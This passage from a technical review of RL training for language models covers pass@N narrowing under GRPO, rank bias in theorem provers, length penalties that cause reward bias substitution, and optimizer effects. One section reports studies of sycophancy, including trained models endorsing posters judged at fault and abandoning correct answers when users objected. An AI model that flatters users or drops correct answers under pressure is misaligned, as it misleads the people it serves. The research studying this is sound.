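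On 200 held-out theorems, training raised pass@N substantially for N up to 16. The improvement shrank as N grew, and at large N the trained model did worse than the model it started from. (The figure for the largest N, 512, comes from a single trial.)

### Why the rare proofs matter

If each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@N is $1-(1-p)^N$. He et al. considered how pass@N changes if training makes every correct proof 20% more likely, which is about as much as clipping allows. The table gives the gain in pass@N in percentage points.

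| Chance of success per attempt | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@32 | Gain in pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/32 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| 1/512 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 6.7 |

A small relative increase $\epsilon$ in the success probability $p$ adds about $\epsilon Np(1-p)^{N-1}$ to pass@N. This gain is largest at $p=1/N$. It is small when $p$ is much higher, because one of the N attempts would have succeeded anyway, and when $p$ is much lower, because all N attempts will probably still fail.

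Ordinary policy-gradient training maximizes only pass@1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a different objective, $\log p$, takes the other values of N into account:

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}\frac1N\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}N$$

However, no objective helps if training never samples a correct proof. For a theorem with $p=1/512$, 94% of groups of 32 samples contain no correct proof, so every advantage in those groups is zero. Since each theorem appeared only once in training, the model could usually improve on such theorems only by learning from other theorems.

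### Ranking proofs by their probability

To see which proofs training had reinforced, He and colleagues reexamined the 32 attempts at each of the first 800 theorems, ranking them by their probability under the starting model. For each rank, they counted how often the correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. They used ranks because the raw probability ratios contained extreme outliers.

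Training raised the probability of a correct proof more often when that proof was more likely at the start, and it almost never did so for the lowest-ranked correct proofs. He et al. call this rank bias.

The ranking has two weaknesses. Every extra token lowers the probability of a whole proof, so the lowest-ranked proofs were probably also among the longest. And neglecting a proof barely lowers pass@N if the same theorem has a more likely one. But the bias also appeared in a toy problem unaffected by length, in which a small network chose one of 128 actions. There, pass@32 fell during training when He and colleagues tested the network with a stricter reward that fewer actions could earn.

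### The unlikeliness reward and extra updates

The unlikeliness reward gives rare correct proofs slightly more credit than common ones. If the likeliest of $G$ attempts has rank 0, the reward is

$$R_i\Big(1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}\Big)$$

With 32 attempts, a correct proof receives a reward of 0.75 if it was the most likely attempt and about 0.99 if it was the least likely. Wrong attempts still receive 0. Training skips groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so that no update depends on rarity alone.

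Training with the unlikeliness reward can make a correct proof less likely, although He and colleagues write that correctness still determines the direction in which training pushes each attempt. If 31 of 32 attempts are correct, the mean reward is about 0.84, so the most likely correct proof has a negative advantage. Making such proofs less likely may be part of why the method works. With the unlikeliness reward and two passes over each batch, the number of distinct proofs fell at first and then recovered, whereas it declined steadily in the other runs.

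Making several passes over each batch also helped by itself. The first update can push common proofs past the clipping limit, so later updates act only on the rarer proofs still within it. The bias towards common proofs remained, but training reinforced all correct proofs more strongly, including the rare ones. Each extra pass added about 70 seconds to the original 190 per batch, and training became unstable at four passes.

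The table counts the training theorems for which at least one of the 32 attempts succeeded.

| Training | Passes per batch | Theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, extra passes | 2 | 8,008 |
| GRPO, extra passes | 3 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 8,065 |

The model attempted each theorem before training on it, so the gains reflect learning from other theorems. On the held-out theorems, both methods raised pass@N at large N, but the unlikeliness reward slightly lowered it at N of 1 and 2.

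The last four runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong as ordinary GRPO's. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone kept pass@N from falling but didn't raise it much above the starting model's, and training still failed to reinforce rare proofs. So the stronger penalty probably explains some, but not all, of the difference from ordinary GRPO.

A larger run on 11,000 theorems, with the unlikeliness reward and two passes, reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the held-out theorems, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. DeepSeek's own version of the prover, trained with GRPO but without the unlikeliness reward, reached 87.5%. GRPO therefore doesn't always lower pass@N at large N, even when it starts from the same model.

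### Unlikely tokens and unlikely proofs

An unlikely proof need not contain any unlikely tokens, so training can neglect it even though unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients. If a proof has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 97%, the whole proof has a probability of only 0.2%, but all its tokens have small gradients. Another proof might be just as rare because of one token with a probability of 0.2%, and that token's gradient would be roughly 30 times as large as that of any token in the first proof.

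The large gradient of an unlikely token also comes from a single draw, whereas common proofs are sampled repeatedly. A proof with a probability of 10% appears about three times in a group of 32, and every copy adds to its reinforcement. One with a probability of 1% appears in only about a quarter of groups. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing partly to this repetition. It adds that raising a very unlikely token's probability hardly changes which paths the model takes later, since the token remains unlikely.

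The method gives less weight to responses the policy is likely to repeat and to tokens that already dominate the distribution at their position. The table shows average pass@64 on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | ReCo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

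Repetition can't fully explain rank bias. The ranking covered only proofs that training had sampled, so at least one update had raised each proof's probability. Updates for other attempts must have cancelled that increase.

### Is the optimizer responsible?

He et al. argue that the GRPO loss doesn't favour likely proofs. Making a proof 20% more likely changes the loss by the same amount whether the proof is rare or common, and for a rare proof that is a smaller absolute increase in probability. They conclude that rank bias is "likely a consequence of the optimizer's biases". Their experiments show the bias and that the two remedies reduce it, but they didn't compare optimizers, so their explanation of the cause is a conjecture. Clipping is unlikely to be the cause, because the ordinary run made only one update per batch.

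Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, offer an explanation that does not depend on a particular optimizer. They agree that the objective does not favor one correct answer over another, and they point to the softmax effect from the earlier example, in which the more likely of two correct tokens pulled further ahead. If each answer has its own logit, the logarithm of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities grows at a rate proportional to $\pi_1-\pi_2$, so the gap keeps widening. In their toy experiment, one randomly determined answer came to dominate even when all the correct answers started out equally likely.

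A widening gap doesn't by itself mean that the rarer proof loses probability, since both could gain at the expense of wrong attempts. Suppose a theorem has one correct proof with a probability of 40% and another with 1%, and the remaining 59% consists of wrong attempts. After one exact gradient step of size 1 on the logits, the rare proof's probability depends on how varied the wrong attempts are:

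| Wrong attempts | Common proof after the step (%) | Rare proof after the step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One, with probability 59% | 51.7 | 1.03 |
| 59, with probability 1% each | 45.9 | 0.91 |

When the wrong attempts are all different, each one loses little probability, and the common proof gains probability at the expense of every rare attempt, right or wrong. Lean proofs can fail in many ways, so this case is probably closer to the experiment. Rank bias could then arise from gradient ascent on a softmax and not from anything specific to AdamW. If gradient ascent on a softmax counts as "the optimizer", the two explanations are consistent.

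Penalizing wrong attempts may also harm correct ones more directly. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that lowering the probability of wrong responses can leave correct ones barely more likely than before, or even less likely. Repeating the toy experiment with exact gradients and then with different optimizers would help to separate these causes.

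### Longer and larger training

He et al. trained on each theorem only once. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen et al. (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training problems, using a simple policy gradient with eight samples per problem. The table shows averages over two harder sets of test problems.

| Passes through the data | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
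|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |

The last 15 passes barely raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6 points. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the starting model had solved. The experiment covers one model and one training set.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found a much smaller loss in three GRPO runs on competition problems, where pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. One run reached its final pass@1 after 300 of its 1,000 updates, when its pass@256 was still 70.2%. Zhou attributes the losses to problems that the starting model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports 654 lost problems of this kind and only 201 lost problems overall,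 which can't both describe the same test set.

Sampling more answers per problem can reduce the narrowing, but a small increase can make it worse. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) calculates how often a group of sampled answers contains both right and wrong answers but misses a particular rare solution. If half of all answers are correct and the rare solution has a probability of 1%, this happens in 49% of groups of 2, 92% of groups of 8, 72% of groups of 32 and under 1% of groups of 512. Very small groups cause less narrowing because they often produce no update. In the paper's experiments on AIME 2025, groups of 8 gave a higher pass@1 than groups of 2 but a lower pass@256. With groups of 8, giving less weight to questions with many correct answers raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of samples per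 problem rises with the computing budget, so larger training runs may narrow less if developers use the extra computation for more samples.

Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, found that DeepSeek's GRPO-trained prover proved 42 of 244 theorems (17%) with 32 attempts each and no more with 64, which suggests severe narrowing. But with 32 attempts on the same benchmark, He and colleagues measured 49% for the same model, so something in Burton's set-up probably held it back. Burton also didn't test the version from just before reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether GRPO caused the plateau.

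Other training runs have raised pass@N even at large N. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Its pass@256 rose from 85.7% to 96.3%. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and 1 only before it. The effect on pass@N may depend on the model's starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32 when applied after supervised fine-tuning but raised it when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. The starting point can't be the only factor, because AuXSpec's model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

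Search agents have improved too. In *KARL* (2026), the trained model's best result from two attempts was better than the original model's best from 16. But 16 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which tested factual recall, the trained models were clearly ahead at up to 64 attempts, but their lead shrank towards 256. AuXSpec's lead also fell, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256.

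## Correcting one bias can create or enlarge another

The unlikeliness reward helped a prover find rare proofs, but it slightly lowered the success rate when the prover had only one or two attempts. Corrections to a reward model can also have side effects, and these are harder to notice because no proof checker can grade an open-ended answer. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study cases where a developer removes one unwanted preference from a reward and the policy shifts towards another. They call this reward bias substitution and produced an example with a length penalty.

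### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general instructions, using rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model that Fein and colleagues had tested for length bias. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each score, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting for 600 steps with each of four random seeds.

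They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, the model also had to give the probability that its answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
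|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one (%) | 71 | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But with the stronger penalty, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower than with no penalty, and the model was more confident in its answers. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model in accuracy and confidence, so GRPO with this reward model doesn't explain these changes by itself.

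The changes at $\lambda=8$ were statistically significant, while those at $\lambda=4$ were borderline at best. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 29% to 52%.

The model became more overconfident, mostly because it got more answers wrong. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and higher confidence accounted for only 4 points of that 19-point increase.

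There was also little length growth to correct. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because it cut them off at 256 tokens. The weaker penalty returned responses to roughly their original length, and clear damage appeared only with the stronger penalty, which made them 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence against an excessive penalty than against one that only prevents growth. It also covers only one policy model, one reward model and one training set.

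### Why the policy shifts to another feature

Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty discouraged hedging. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. A hedge also makes the answer longer, and ten extra tokens reduce the reward by another 0.8 points at $\lambda=8$. The reward model and the penalty therefore both push the policy towards sounding certain.

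This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers didn't measure whether the trained policy's reward had come to depend more on confidence. They suggest checking this by comparing responses of equal length to the same prompt.

A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The model abandoned 58% of its correct answers without a penalty, 65% at $\lambda=4$ and 60% at $\lambda=8$.

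The earlier calculation of how a KL penalty limits length growth extends to several features. Suppose the features follow a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward adds them up with weights $c$. The optimal policy then shifts their averages by

$$\frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

A weight on one feature therefore also shifts every feature correlated with it. For example, suppose that $\beta=1$ and the reward is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, although only accuracy matters. Longer answers tend to hedge, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence. Longer answers also tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of +0.5, while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

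Training on this reward raises average length by 1.0 standard deviation, confidence by 0.5 and accuracy by 1.5. If a developer removes the length term, average length does not change, but the increase in confidence doubles to 1.0 and the increase in accuracy falls to 1.0.

Different correlations lead to different outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether they raise the true reward (accuracy, in this example) and whether they change any other unwanted feature.

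| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Neutral bias substitution |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
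| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect on either |

The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate the correction. A length correction fitted to human judgements may work while one fitted to a language model's judgements fails, or the reverse.

The classification counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a welcome one. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, removing the length term would also lower confidence by 0.5, and the outcome would still count as contaminated or as a substitution. Readers of these labels therefore need to check whether the other feature increased or decreased.

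### The limits of testing on fixed data

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Suppose that length, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated in that set. Each response's original, corrected and true rewards then stay the same across all six rows of the table, because the rows differ only in the policy that the developer is about to train. Any score calculated from the test set is therefore also the same for every row, even if the developer knows the true rewards.

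Lamparth and colleagues prove this impossibility result for the four outcomes in which the true reward changes. The proof assumes that training reaches the optimum under a KL penalty. It uses normal distributions and simple sums of features only to make the calculation easy, since one example is enough to show that no such score always works.

A more important condition is that the test responses don't come from the reference policy. If they do, and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each response by $e^{R/\beta}$. The estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

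The result shows that tests on fixed data can fail, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and how well the resulting policies scored on other reward models was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 under PPO. Such a benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular correction has worked.

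Lamparth and colleagues also found failures in practice when they re-evaluated *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which had nearly removed the correlation between score and length across pooled prompts. Each of five reward models picked the best of 64 responses to general instructions, before and after the correction. In comparisons that adjust for length, the corrected picks won significantly less than half the time for two reward models (48.7% and 48.2%) and significantly more than half for two others (50.4% and 51.2%). On GSM8K, the accuracy of one reward model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

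The activation-based correction by Fein and colleagues did better, winning between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons for four of the reward models. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, it won only 46.2%.

### Testing the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward, either by picking the best of several responses or with a short training run, and then examining its responses. A developer should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside an independent measure of quality, and repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the full correction was too strong; otherwise, removing the feature probably also removed useful information.

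They prove that this approach can identify the outcome, but the proof adds little to the definitions, because each outcome is defined as a combination of the changes that the test measures. The difficult part is choosing what to measure. In their experiment, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the features it tracks, and there may be many others. Another group audited Skywork-Llama-8B and found ten features that it rewarded but that a language model judge rated as worse, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details.

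Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that its mitigation succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality.

One of the five is the length-balancing experiment by Singhal and colleagues. Balancing the data helped on Stack, but on RLCD the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Two of the others, including the activation-based correction, are among the five because of the new tests with 64 responses. For most of the 30 works, the survey shows only that evidence is missing, and some of those corrections may well have succeeded.

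### A negligible penalty at full strength

A correction to the reward can also interact with how GRPO calculates the update. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, using 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the trainer subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| Tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | +0.0015 | +1.34 |
| 200 | 0.998 | +0.0005 | +0.45 |
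| 300 | 0.997 | −0.0005 | −0.45 |
| 400 | 0.996 | −0.0015 | −1.34 |

Without the penalty, every advantage would be zero. With it, the rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.0011, and dividing by this turns differences of a thousandth of a point into advantages as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. A penalty ten times as large would give the same advantages. (The small constant that software adds to the standard deviation matters only for very weak penalties. With a constant of 0.0001, the largest advantage here is still 1.23, but it falls to 0.13 if the penalty is 100 times smaller.)

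If the 400-token answer were wrong, the standard deviation would be 0.43, and the 100-token answer's advantage would exceed the 300-token answer's by only 0.005. When all four answers are correct, the difference is 1.79, so the same penalty has nearly 400 times the effect.

Groups in which every response is correct become more common as the model improves. With eight responses per question, they make up 43% of groups at a success rate of 90%, and 92% at 99%. A length penalty that seemed harmless early in training can therefore produce most of the update later. If the trainer also penalizes wrong answers for length, groups with no correct answer train the model to give shorter wrong answers, which could make it less likely to work through hard questions.

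Some trainers might welcome part of this effect, since it makes the model prefer the shorter of two correct answers while correctness still dominates in groups with both right and wrong answers. But they can no longer adjust the penalty's size to control how strongly training shortens answers to questions the model has mastered.

Filtering out uninformative groups may not help when the reward includes a length penalty. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps only responses whose advantage is not zero. With rewards of 0 and 1, this removes groups in which every answer is correct, but those groups pass the filter if a length penalty gives their answers different rewards. A trainer can avoid this by filtering on correctness alone. Another option is to calculate the advantages from correctness and subtract the length penalty afterwards, as FRPO does with its KL penalty.

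The same thing happens less dramatically with reward models. Suppose the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 4 and the length penalties have a standard deviation of 1, with no correlation between them. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, the penalty contributes 0.24 standard deviations to the advantage. If the responses later become more alike in quality and the standard deviation of the scores falls to 1, the penalty contributes 0.71, although its coefficient hasn't changed. A fixed $\lambda$, as in the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, can therefore become a stronger correction as training goes on.

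### AdamW and the scale of the reward

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the all-correct group stay between −0.0015 and +0.0015. However, AdamW can bring some of the problem back, because it largely cancels the scale of the rewards. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly, it moves each parameter by

$$\xi\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

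where $\xi$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every reward by $\phi$ changes the step to $\xi\,\phi m/(\phi\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, so $\phi$ cancels when $\epsilon$ is negligible. A trainer who wants smaller steps should therefore lower the learning rate, because shrinking the rewards does almost nothing.

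The constant $\epsilon$ is not always negligible. PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement learning software uses $10^{-5}$. If a parameter's gradients are typically around $10^{-5}$, the larger constant halves its steps, and multiplying the rewards by ten makes the steps 82% larger. With the default, the same change makes them only about 0.1% larger. Fontana and Simoni note that papers often omit the value of $\epsilon$, which makes such effects hard to spot.

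A KL penalty also makes the scale of the rewards matter, because larger rewards outweigh the penalty. This applies only to methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, since that division removes the scale. Of the ten methods that Fontana and Simoni compare, six divide by the standard deviation, including GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, while Dr. GRPO and the version of GRPO used for *DeepSeek-V3.2* do not. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a correction may change the scale of a reward, and so the trained policy, without changing how the reward ranks responses. Their warning applies less to methods that divide by the standard deviation. Under ordinary GRPO, for example, a uniform change of scale has almost no effect.

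AdamW rescales the gradient of the whole batch, not of each group. As long as a batch contains enough groups with both right and wrong answers, their gradients dominate and a tiny length penalty has little effect. But if the model gets almost everything right, the penalty supplies most of the remaining gradient. As $v$, the running average of squared gradients, shrinks, AdamW enlarges the steps until the penalty again moves the parameters at nearly full speed. This takes thousands of updates at a common setting, where $v$ keeps 99.9% of its value at each update, so the effect may not appear in short runs.

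### Momentum beyond the clipping range

AdamW's momentum $m$ can also push the policy past the clipping range when a trainer makes several updates on the same batch, because $m$ still contains earlier gradients after clipping has zeroed the current one.

Suppose a token with positive advantage starts at a probability of 0.10, which puts its clipping limit at 0.12. Only this token's logit changes, and each full AdamW step raises it by 0.1. After three steps, the probability is 0.13 and clipping sets its gradient to zero. If $m$ keeps 90% of its value at each update, the next updates still raise the logit by 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and so on. After eight updates in total, the probability is 0.18, about 50% above the limit.

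Fontana and Simoni point out that nothing in the clipped objective then pulls the probability back until the policy generates new samples. In practice, a KL penalty or the gradients of other tokens may oppose the drift, so the overshoot will often be smaller than in this example.

GRPO-style methods also work with one update per batch, when clipping never takes effect. Some researchers suggest on this basis that trainers may not need clipping at all. But the policy has no chance to drift from its samples when it is updated only once per batch, so the result doesn't show that clipping is unnecessary with eight or sixteen updates per batch.
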